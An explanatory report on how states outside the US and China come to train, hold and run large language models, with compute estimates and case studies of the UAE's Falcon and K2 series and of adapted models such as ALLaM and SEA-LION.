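# The spread of capable AI models to small and new state actors

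## What it means for AI models to proliferate

The proliferation of AI models is the growth in the number of states that can make, hold or run models of a given capability. Most of these models are large language models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT. Companies in the United States and China have built nearly all of the top-ranked ones. The two countries also have about 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running the most advanced models, according to figures cited in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Since 2023, governments elsewhere have begun to train their own models or adapt existing ones. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon is an early example.

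### What a model is

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units that pass signals forward, and a weight as the strength of one connection between two units. To train the network, the developer starts with random weights and feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For most of training, the network's task is to predict the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. "Parameters" means nearly the same as "weights", and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

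Developers train AI models in two stages. Pre-training on a huge and varied body of text gives the model its general ability. This takes leading developers weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computation and more human labour. Fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, continues training on a narrower set of examples, and a different developer can do it later if it has the model's weights. Running the finished model is called inference. The model takes in a user's text and produces its answer one token at a time.

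Whoever has the weights and suitable chips can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards without anyone's permission. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that a thief can copy stolen weights across the internet, which is impossible with centrifuges or uranium ore.

### How much computation training takes

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A simple estimate is

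C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The derivation goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Passing one token forward through the network takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about twice as many. That makes 6N per token, and the developer repeats it for D tokens. For a fixed budget, then, a bigger model has to make do with less text, a trade-off that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) draws out.

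The formula is rough and omits the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also warns that leaving out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) biases estimates for small models. The formula is still good enough to judge whether a state's project is within a factor of two or a factor of a hundred of somebody else's.

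Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For these models, N should be the number of parameters active per token. For example, CNAS lists A.X K1, a South Korean model that a consortium under SK Telecom built with government support, at 519 billion total parameters, 33 billion active parameters, and about 10 trillion training tokens. The estimate is 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 519 billion parameters would overstate it nearly sixteenfold. The estimate is also consistent with the hardware used. The consortium ran between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, which implies 200 to 300 trillion operations per second from each chip, well below the chip's maximum.

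The computation needed for inference can be estimated the same way. Each token takes about 2N operations, so inference has used as much computation as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it was trained on. For A.X K1 that would be 30 trillion tokens. If ten million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would reach that total in 300 days. Memory is a separate constraint that depends on the total parameter count, because every sub-network has to be held in memory. At one byte per parameter, A.X K1's weights alone would need four chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each.

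### Making, holding and running

Researchers have used "proliferation" in different senses. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses it to mean that more actors can reproduce a dangerous capability by training a model themselves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) includes the spread of copies through open release or theft. One of its examples is LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, uses the word most broadly, for a pattern of development in which models are smaller, more decentralised and harder for regulators to see.

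Training a model, holding a copy and running it at scale require different resources. Training takes roughly 6ND operations of compute, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, along with data and expertise. Holding a copy requires downloading and storing it. Running it at scale takes chips in proportion to the number of users, for as long as they use it.

An actor that holds a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it at the scale it needs. *Frontier AI Regulation* observes that using a trained model costs vastly less than creating one, so many more actors can misuse a model than could build it. That is true of a single user or a small group, but a government that wants to serve its whole civil service or population faces the 300-day arithmetic above. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) includes this distinction in a model of release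 decisions, as a delay between the publication of weights and the date when a given actor can use them. One of his examples, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, runs on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Another, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot, the Chinese company that published its weights in July 2026, recommends a system of at least 64 accelerators.

Under the definition, proliferation occurs even when a state downloads a foreign model and does nothing else, because the state now holds something it did not have before. But any government with an internet connection and a few terabytes of storage could have downloaded Kimi K3 on the day of its release, so a count of states that hold such a model would soon include almost all of them. The count is informative only when considered with each state's hardware. Even a state with poor hardware may have some capability. *The Open-Weight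 Paradox* (2026) argues that states without GPUs can download smaller models, run them on conventional servers and adapt them to local needs.

Fine-tuning is harder to classify. K2 Think, which the Emirati university MBZUAI and the technology group G42 released in September 2025, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba (Chavez 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*). The project gave the UAE a new set of weights and showed skill in post-training, a stage that Bengio and colleagues find accounts for an increasing share of recent capability gains. But the model's general ability began with Alibaba's pre-training run, and fine-tuning can be very cheap. In 2023, Stanford researchers adapted LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600. A good fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that its maker could replace the foreign base model if the supplier stopped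 publishing new ones.

A state that trains a model from scratch, meaning from random starting weights, on rented foreign chips has the staff and the method, and it keeps the weights when the lease ends. But it can't be sure of training another, because the owner of the chips, or the owner's government, may refuse. This should count as the ability to train, with a note that somebody else can withdraw it. That note may still apply when the chips are inside the country. For example, Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" has more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs in the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates the cloud service.

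| What the state does | Ability to train | Holds the weights | Ability to run at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads a foreign model | Not shown | Yes | Only with enough chips |
| Fine-tunes a foreign model | Post-training only | Yes, including its own version | Only with enough chips |
| Trains from scratch on rented foreign chips | Yes, while it can rent | Yes | While it can rent, or on chips of its own |

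### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods. Companies and governments often call both "open source", but the difference matters for proliferation because publishing weights spreads only the model itself, while publishing the data and code also spreads knowledge of how to make one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. Even with a fully open release, another developer still needs the compute to train the model.

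The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, takes a middle position by accepting "sufficiently detailed data information" in place of the training data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that this remains contested, and reserves "fully open" for releases that include everything needed for independent reproduction. Labels for particular models also vary. For example, gpt-oss is "partially open" in that paper's scheme and open-weight in Commey's.

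New entrants are states outside the United States and China, or bodies those states back, that have begun to produce their own models. They publish most of their models, so a state that learns to train a model usually adds to those every other state can download. Chavez, a co-author of the CNAS index, found that of 50 government-backed model projects up to January 2026, 43 had released their weights in some form or had announced that they would.

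### Small states and middle powers

"Small" and "new" describe different things. The UAE, Singapore and Switzerland have small populations, and all three have recently backed their own models. Small states are not necessarily poor. CNAS attributes nearly two-thirds of all disclosed sovereign AI investment to the UAE and Japan, although its totals combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent.

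South Korea and India are also new to this activity, but they are better described as middle powers than as small states. Middle powers have real economic or technical weight but cannot match the United States or China across all of AI. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries by how many layers of the AI industry they lead in, from minerals and energy up to applications. Its chart groups both countries as "stack builders" and credits South Korea with leadership in computing hardware, networks and applications, although its text lists South Korea among the specialists in particular layers. The chart shows the UAE as a specialist in one or two layers. CNAS's data also place India and South Korea among the few jurisdictions with working programmes in all three of compute, models and data. A method that worked for South Korea may therefore depend on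 an industrial base that a small state lacks.

The term has no settled meaning in international relations, and some AI researchers define it differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has influence through its market, its region or its rules. The frontier is the best capability any developer has reached at a given date, and the paper uses the 10²⁶ operations in California's Senate Bill 53 as a practical threshold. France and Canada are its boundary cases, since Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there but fall below the threshold on estimated compute. A.X K1, at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, falls below it by a factor of fifty. The paper's definition suits a study of who can regulate AI, but economic and technical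 weight is a more useful test of who can build it.

### How many governments are trying

Governments usually call these efforts sovereign AI, meaning government-backed work to control AI infrastructure, models or data at home and depend less on foreign suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that definitions differ between organisations and that in practice countries seek "partial sovereignty", controlling some layers of the technology and buying others.

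The CNAS index is the broadest available count of such projects. It includes initiatives that have government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. One project qualified in January 2023. By mid-2026, there were 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The pace remains high, with 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. But the projects are unevenly distributed. Ten countries have nearly 40 percent of them, and 40 percent of the countries have only one project each.

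These figures count projects, which vary greatly in size. A grant of about $4.2 million for shared computing at the University of Cape Town counts as one entry, as does Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud. Some of the projects do not exist yet, such as a Spanish health-research supercomputer for which the index has no chip type. The rule also excludes private models without public funding.

Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the 184 projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent, with a project that spans several layers counted in each. Among new projects in the first half of 2026, infrastructure's share was 80 percent and data's was 5 percent. Data centres and supercomputers help a state run models, and perhaps train them, but a new data centre doesn't show that anyone in the country knows how to train a model. The relevant evidence for that is the number of models trained from scratch. CNAS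 counted 21 of them in June 2026, out of roughly 63 model projects, and that was more than double the number of from-scratch models at the end of 2024.

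## Training from scratch: the UAE's Falcon and K2 models

The United Arab Emirates has trained large models from scratch at two institutions in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body, made the Falcon series, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) made the K2 series. Both have described their methods in more detail than most commercial developers do.

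*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023) describes three models with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. TII began writing the software and preparing the data in August 2022, started training in December, and finished in the first half of 2023.

### Turning the web into training text

Raw text costs a new entrant almost nothing. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes copies of billions of web pages, which may hold upwards of 50 to 100 trillion tokens. But most of this text is spam, menus, adult content, machine-generated filler or duplicates. Many developers in 2022 believed that a good model also needed hand-picked sources such as books and scientific papers, which are laborious to collect and soon run out. TII put its effort into cleaning web text instead.

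Its pipeline first filtered pages by web address, using a blocklist of adult sites and a score for suspicious names. It then extracted the main text from each page's code, because Common Crawl's own text files still contained navigation menus. A language classifier kept only the English pages, leaving about 48 percent of the original documents. Simple rules then removed pages with heavy repetition, unusual length or too many symbols, along with stray lines such as "like" counters, which reduced the share to 23 percent.

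Deduplication halved the data again. A technique called MinHash gave similar documents similar short signatures, so the software could find near-copies without comparing every pair in full. A second pass deleted passages that appeared word for word in more than one place. About 12 percent of the original documents remained, forming RefinedWeb, a dataset of roughly 5 trillion English tokens. The work used up to 20,000 cores on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, and Almazrouei and colleagues describe data processing as far cheaper than training.

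To check the result, the team trained two models of 1 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. The model trained on RefinedWeb averaged 59.8 on a set of language tasks, compared with 57.8 for the one trained on The Pile, a well-known curated collection. The difference is modest, but TII only needed the web text to be no worse, since there was so much more of it.

The final training mix was 76 percent English web text and 8 percent web text in other, mainly European, languages. Books, online conversations, code and technical writing made up the rest. Code was only 3 percent, partly because the team had not finished processing more of it when training began. The model card warns that the models are unlikely to work well beyond English and European languages written in the Latin alphabet. TII had therefore not designed the first Falcon models for Arabic.

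### Choosing a size

TII expected to have between 30,000 and 50,000 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. TII used the 2022 Chinchilla study from Google's DeepMind to decide how to divide this between model size and training text. The study found that for a fixed training budget the two should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. TII treated this as an upper limit on size and a lower limit on text, because a bigger model takes more computation every time somebody uses it. TII trained the largest Falcon on 19 tokens per parameter.

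Before committing the budget, the team tested its choices on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on 30 and 60 billion tokens respectively. Each test took between a night and a few days on 32 to 64 chips. By the 6ND formula, each smaller model needed about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, a twenty-thousandth of the final run, so a developer can make many mistakes at this scale without using much of its compute.

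Much of the design came from published work. TII began with the architecture of PaLM, a Google model, and tested each element separately. Changes to the architecture made the model faster to train and run but did not raise its scores, whereas better data did. To set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, the team tried several values during the opening phase of a run and kept the one that gave the lowest error. A newer method for setting hyperparameters (the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate) did no better than this simple approach, and neither did a new optimisation algorithm.

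### Training on 4,096 rented chips

TII trained the models on Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, using 384 for each of the two smaller models and up to 4,096 for Falcon-180B. It chose chips with 40 gigabytes of memory, which were cheaper and easier to get than the 80-gigabyte version. Each chip had a network connection of 50 gigabits per second, compared with 200 in the best systems of the time. The chips have to exchange results at every step of training, and they sit idle if the exchange is slow.

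Memory was the other difficulty. During training, every parameter needs about 20 bytes, for the weight itself, the correction the algorithm has just calculated, and running averages of earlier corrections. For 180 billion parameters that is 3,600 gigabytes, as much as 90 of these chips hold. So the team wrote its own software, Gigatron, to split the work in three ways at once:

- Eight chips inside one server shared the calculations of each layer. This needs the fastest links, which exist only within a server.
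- Eight such servers each held a consecutive block of the model's 80 layers and passed their results to the next.
- Sixty-four copies of this arrangement worked on different text and then combined their corrections.

Each of the 64 copies used 64 chips (8 × 8), for a total of 4,096. Gigatron also divided the running averages among the copies instead of storing all of them in each. This reduced the memory for one copy from 3,600 to 765 gigabytes, or about 12 gigabytes per chip, and left room for intermediate results.

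The cloud added problems that a dedicated supercomputer would not have had. Amazon did not reveal which servers were close to one another, so the team measured the connection speeds between them and assigned the work that needed the most communication to servers near one another. One day on 4,096 chips equals 11 years on a single chip, so some hardware was always failing, usually because of corrupted memory. Each restart also brought a new set of unidentified machines, which the software had to test before using. The model's error jumped suddenly nine times during the 180B run, and each time the team went back to an earlier saved copy and skipped the next billion tokens.

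Training the Falcon models did not require a national supercomputer. Almazrouei and colleagues found that limited bandwidth slowed training only slightly for models of up to 180 billion parameters. Engineers who could write and run software like Gigatron were probably scarcer than suitable hardware, and the open-source tools of 2022 could not replace that software.

### What Falcon-180B cost

The formula for training compute gives

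6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The paper's figure is 43,500 petaflop/s-days, which is also about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This match doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because the paper's figure probably comes from the same formula.

The GPU-hours are a better check. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, put the total at about 7 million when TII released the model in September 2023. At that total, each chip averaged 150 trillion operations per second, a little under half of the A100's maximum of 312 trillion, which is believable for a well-run job. The run would have lasted 71 days with all 4,096 chips in use throughout.

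In 2023 Amazon's list price for a server with eight of these chips was about $32.77 an hour, or $4.10 per chip. With a three-year commitment it was about $1.45 per chip. Seven million chip-hours would cost about $29 million at the list price and $10 million with the three-year commitment. A customer of this size negotiates its own price, so the estimate is good only to within a factor of two or three. It covers only the final run, not salaries, data processing or experiments. The 7B and 40B models would have added little to the cost, since together they used 8 percent as much computation.

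Even $29 million is less than 1% of the $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, so money was not the main obstacle for a rich state training a model of this size in 2023.

### How the licences changed

TII published Falcon-40B in May 2023 under its own licence, which set a 10 percent royalty on commercial users' revenue above $1 million. Within days it replaced this with Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software without paying royalties. Falcon-7B had the same terms.

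Falcon-180B had a different licence, which allowed commercial use but listed prohibited uses and required companies to get separate permission from TII before offering the model to others as a shared hosted service. The later general-purpose models also have TII's own licence, which adapts Apache 2.0 and adds an acceptable-use policy.

Falcon-180B is open-weight but not fully open. TII released 600 billion of RefinedWeb's 5 trillion tokens and kept its training software, Gigatron, proprietary. Another state could have learned a good deal from the paper, but to reproduce the model it would have had to write its own training software and rebuild most of the dataset.

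### Falcon after 2023: smaller models and Arabic

Falcon-180B remains the largest model in the series. Falcon 2, released in May 2024, had 11 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, and one version could also read images. Falcon 3 followed in December 2024, with models from 1 to 10 billion parameters. TII fully pre-trained only the 7B model, using 14 trillion tokens and 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. That run took about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a sixth of what Falcon-180B had used. To make the 10B model, TII duplicated some of the 7B's layers and continued training. To make the 1B and 3B models, it cut parts out of a larger model and trained the remainder on the larger model's outputs, a form of distillation.

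TII changed the architecture with Falcon-H1 in May 2025. Falcon-180B and most other language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate each new token to the earlier ones. Attention requires the model to keep a record of every earlier token in every layer. Falcon-180B stores 8 pairs of 64-number lists per token in each of its 80 layers, at two bytes per number, or about 164 kilobytes per token. That adds up to a third of a gigabyte for the 2,048 tokens it could handle at once, and would reach 16 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Each additional user with a text of that length would need another 16 gigabytes.

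Mamba, an alternative to attention, keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it after each token, so its memory use doesn't grow as the text gets longer. But the summary has to discard detail, so a pure Mamba model is worse at retrieving an exact name or number from far back in the text. Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer and combines their outputs. Its record of earlier tokens still grows with the text, but more slowly than in a comparable Transformer because it has few attention heads. The larger versions accept about 256,000 tokens.

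The largest Falcon-H1 model has 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Falcon-180B, so it takes much less computation to run. However, TII trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which brought its training compute to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as Falcon-180B's in 2023.

Falcon-H1R, released in January 2026, is a 7B reasoning model, meaning it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. TII fine-tuned Falcon-H1's 7B model on long worked solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The hybrid design suits long outputs, and a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens for one question.

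Meanwhile, TII turned to Arabic. It released Falcon Arabic, a 7B model built on Falcon 3, in May 2025. Falcon-H1 Arabic followed in January 2026 in three sizes up to 34B. Falcon-Emirati, released in October 2026, is aimed at the UAE's own variety of Arabic. An Emirati institute has better access than a foreign company to native speakers who can write and judge text in that dialect, and foreign companies have less reason to try. The 2023 Falcon models were mainly English and had up to 180 billion parameters, whereas the series now concentrates on small models and on Arabic.

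### K2-V2: a larger model with its data published

MBZUAI continued to train large models and published much more of the process. Its K2 series belongs to LLM360, a project that aims to release everything about a model's development. The project's earlier K2 model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a dense model, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token. MBZUAI released the model in December 2025. It was pre-trained on 12.25 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third more than Falcon-180B's, although K2-V2 has less than half as many parameters.

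K2's data pipeline resembles Falcon's. It filters and deduplicates 99 Common Crawl snapshots down to about 3.5 trillion words of English. The K2 team then restored some of the repetition so that the model would see the better documents more often. It judged quality partly by how many years a document had stayed on the web. Arabic was the main focus of the multilingual data. The team also built the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to suit both English and Arabic. A tokenizer made for English breaks Arabic words into many small pieces, which makes Arabic slower and more expensive to process.

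About 950 billion words of the corpus were synthetic, more than a quarter as much text as the unique English web portion. The team gave documents from its web collection to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from the French company Mistral, and had it write questions and answers about them. K2-V2 started from random weights, so it counts as trained from scratch, but a foreign model wrote part of its training data.

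K2-V2's design also had a foreign precedent in Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has the same number of layers, width and attention heads. The team consulted Llama's published learning rate when it chose its own, and small-scale experiments then confirmed the choice. For the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments, a scaling rule gave 1,136 sequences, and the team used 1,200 to fit its hardware. The model stopped improving when the learning rate fell below 1 percent of its peak, so the team changed the schedule during the run to keep the rate at that level.

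K2 Think V2, a reasoning model built on K2-V2, came out in January 2026. MBZUAI (2026) describes it as the first version of K2 Think that is open from end to end, starting with the pre-training data. The original version could not be fully open because it was built on Qwen, a Chinese model whose training data Alibaba has not published.

### K2 Horizon: six models at once

In September 2026 MBZUAI released K2 Horizon, a family of six models. Four are dense, with 0.9, 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The other two are mixture-of-experts models. One has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion per token, and the flagship has 375 billion and uses 23 billion. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report, gives each model's parameter count and number of training tokens, which is enough to estimate its training compute.

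| Model | Parameters used per token | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter used | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²² |
| Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 1.0 trillion | 25 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion | 175 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 5,700 | 2.7 × 10²² |
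| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5,800 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 3,200 | 9.1 × 10²³ |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 680 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 36B | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4,700 | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The dense 32B model took about twice as much computation to train as the flagship, because it uses more parameters per token and was trained on more text. The flagship used a little over half as much compute as Falcon-180B and close to the same amount as South Korea's A.X K1. At the speed implied by the A.X K1 run, on the same type of chip, the flagship's pre-training would have taken 2 to 3 million chip-hours. Training all six models took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twelfth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law.

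These counts leave out the two tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. vLLM's guide to running the flagship, *K2-Horizon-375B*, lists 26.67 billion active parameters instead of 23.6 billion. The difference of 3.1 billion matches the size of the two tables, which each hold 6,144 numbers for each of the 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary. Including them would raise the flagship's compute to at most 2.4 × 10²⁴.

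In most of the flagship's layers, each token goes through 8 of 192 specialised sub-networks and one that all tokens share. This follows a design by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The 3.7B, 7B and 32B models take their dimensions from three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. MBZUAI also had new ideas of its own, such as using mixture-of-experts inside the attention mechanism of the 36B model, where a router picks 4 of 64 sub-networks to produce part of the record that attention keeps for each token. Late in pre-training, this model scored 1.2 to 3.7 points below the dense 32B model on four tests, with one-seventh of the active parameters and the same training data.

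The team again used small experiments to choose settings for the large runs. It found that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of active parameters, so a model with four times as many needs about half the rate. For the flagship's batch size, it started close to the figure DeepSeek had published for its V3 model, about 67 million tokens. It scaled this down for three small models, then tried half the scaled size. Halving reduced training error by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. Error on unseen text improved by less, and for one model not at all, but the team still halved the flagship's batch size.

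K2 Horizon's pre-training used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, or 45 percent of the 22-trillion-token corpus that four of the models share. The report also gives the 10 trillion figure for the flagship, which was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. If all the synthetic text went into that run, it made up two-thirds of the total. Either way, K2 Horizon relied far more on synthetic text than K2-V2, whose team deliberately used mostly natural text in pre-training.

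A shorter stage called mid-training followed, on another 1.9 trillion tokens. It increased the length of text the flagship can handle from about 8,000 tokens to about 500,000 and introduced examples of a model using software tools to carry out tasks. In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to make five specialised copies of the model, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged the copies' weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and fine-tuned the result. Post-training took 13.3 days.

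K2 was trained on better hardware than Falcon. Each server had eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, eight times what TII had used for Falcon. The flagship K2 model needs a full server to run. Its weights take up 758 gigabytes at full precision, and eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory.

### Which of the promised data and code are out

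When it launched K2 Horizon on 3 September, MBZUAI (2026) announced that every model was fully open, with weights, code, training data and methodology, but this was not yet true of all of them. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), the part of MBZUAI that built the series, offered only the final weights for the flagship and promised the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code for later (IFM, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*). It made the same promise for the 36B model (IFM, *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*). It already described the 7B model's checkpoints, data and code as public (IFM, *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*).

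The technical report, which came later, shows that MBZUAI has mostly kept its promise. *K2-Horizon* links to 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data. The code includes the training framework, which TII had withheld for Falcon. For the mid-training and post-training data, MBZUAI has released only the programs that generate it, so another developer would have to rerun them and might not get identical text. The models and most of the datasets are under the Apache 2.0 licence, without TII's extra conditions. The main web dataset has a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution.

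The launch statement also claimed that a new technique for producing several tokens at once makes the models roughly three times as fast, but the technical report gives a gain of up to 2.2 times.

### Who paid and who did the work

Public money from Abu Dhabi supports both series. TII belongs to the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council, and the government founded MBZUAI in 2019. Neither institution has published a full budget for its models. MBZUAI announced K2 Think V2 with G42 and Cerebras, a Californian chip company in which G42 has invested. The K2 team also took several of its rules for setting hyperparameters from research by Shane Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras. Cerebras and Amazon are among the companies that run K2 Horizon for paying users.

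The Falcon team was small. The paper has 14 authors, and its list of contributions credits the distributed training software to only two of them, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow. Both worked for LightOn, a Paris start-up that developed Falcon with TII. So did Julien Launay, one of the project's three leaders, and Guilherme Penedo, who worked on the web data. Pannier, Hesslow and Launay later left to found a company, Adaptive ML. TII kept the weights and the code, but it had to continue without the two people who had written the distributed training software, the hardest part of the code.

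MBZUAI has hired abroad more permanently, setting up IFM in May 2025 with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The two contacts named on the K2-V2 and K2 Horizon reports are Eric Xing, the university's president, and Hector Liu, who directs the Silicon Valley laboratory. MBZUAI says this arrangement places frontier development in the UAE while drawing on talent elsewhere, but it does not say how many of the researchers work in Abu Dhabi.

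## Building on another country's open model

Most governments that want a national model start from one that a foreign company has already trained. In the January 2026 edition of the CNAS index, 40 of the 50 government-backed model projects disclosed how they were building their models. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 23 of those 40 used an existing open-weight model, and four of the 23 also trained a model from scratch.

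The main attraction is lower cost. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that national models trained from scratch soon fall behind the frontier, so governments should pay for the skills to adapt open models instead. In the foreword, Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, makes a similar case. His government chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for its national model, and he says sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer.

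### Teaching a model a new language

Two state-backed projects have described their methods in detail. ALLaM, an Arabic and English model, comes from the Saudi Data and AI Authority. SEA-LION, a series of models for Southeast Asian languages, comes from AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore.

The builder first picks a base model, usually by testing candidates in the target languages. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose Gemma 2 because it had the best multilingual scores for its size. They also applied their method to Meta's Llama 3.1 to check that the method worked on a weaker base.

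Llama 2's tokenizer often splits Arabic words into single characters, so Arabic text uses up the model's context sooner. In *ALLaM*, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) trained a second tokenizer on Arabic and added its tokens to Llama's. Each new token needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The team split each new token with the old tokenizer and used the average of the pieces' embeddings as its starting value. The model learned Arabic much faster this way than when the new embeddings started as random numbers.

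Changing the vocabulary can also damage the model's existing knowledge. *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (2024) attributes this to adding many unfamiliar tokens at once, and its model, AraLLaMA, gains Arabic tokens gradually during training.

AI Singapore built SEA-LION v4.8, released in September 2026, on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and kept Nemotron's tokenizer. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that this tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. A context of 128,000 tokens therefore holds only as much Tamil as about 26,000 tokens did with the previous tokenizer.

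The third step is continued pre-training, in which the model does the same next-token prediction on new text. This can cause "catastrophic forgetting", where the model loses old abilities as it gains new ones. Builders limit this by mixing in text in the original language and changing the weights in small steps. Bari and colleagues used 45 percent Arabic and 55 percent English, and kept the low learning rate at which Llama 2's training had ended. They had only 270 billion tokens of natural Arabic, so they machine-translated English text to get 270 billion more. The translated text also helped the model keep its English. For SEA-LION v3, Ng and colleagues settled on 55 percent Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent English and 20 percent code after small trial runs.

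| Adapted model | Base | Tokens added | Compute added (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-13B | Llama 2 13B | 1.2 trillion | 9.4 × 10²² |
| ALLaM-70B | Llama 2 70B | 600 billion | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| SEA-LION v3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 200 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | Gemma 2 9B | 200 billion | 1.1 × 10²² |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | 33.5 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

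The largest SEA-LION v4.8 model needed about a two-thousandth of the compute that MBZUAI used to pre-train K2-V2. Its continued pre-training ran on 32 Nvidia H200 chips for just under eight days, and its post-training started with 112 chips and lasted one day. Together they took about 8,700 chip-hours, which would cost under $90,000 even at $10 per chip-hour, compared with $10 million or more for Falcon-180B. Neither figure includes staff, data or experiments.

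Developing a model can take much more compute than pre-training it. Bari and colleagues put the whole ALLaM effort at about 5 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Pre-training their four models should have taken only 1.0 to 1.3 million of those hours, based on the 6ND formula and the chip speeds they measured. The rest presumably went on experiments, failed runs and post-training.

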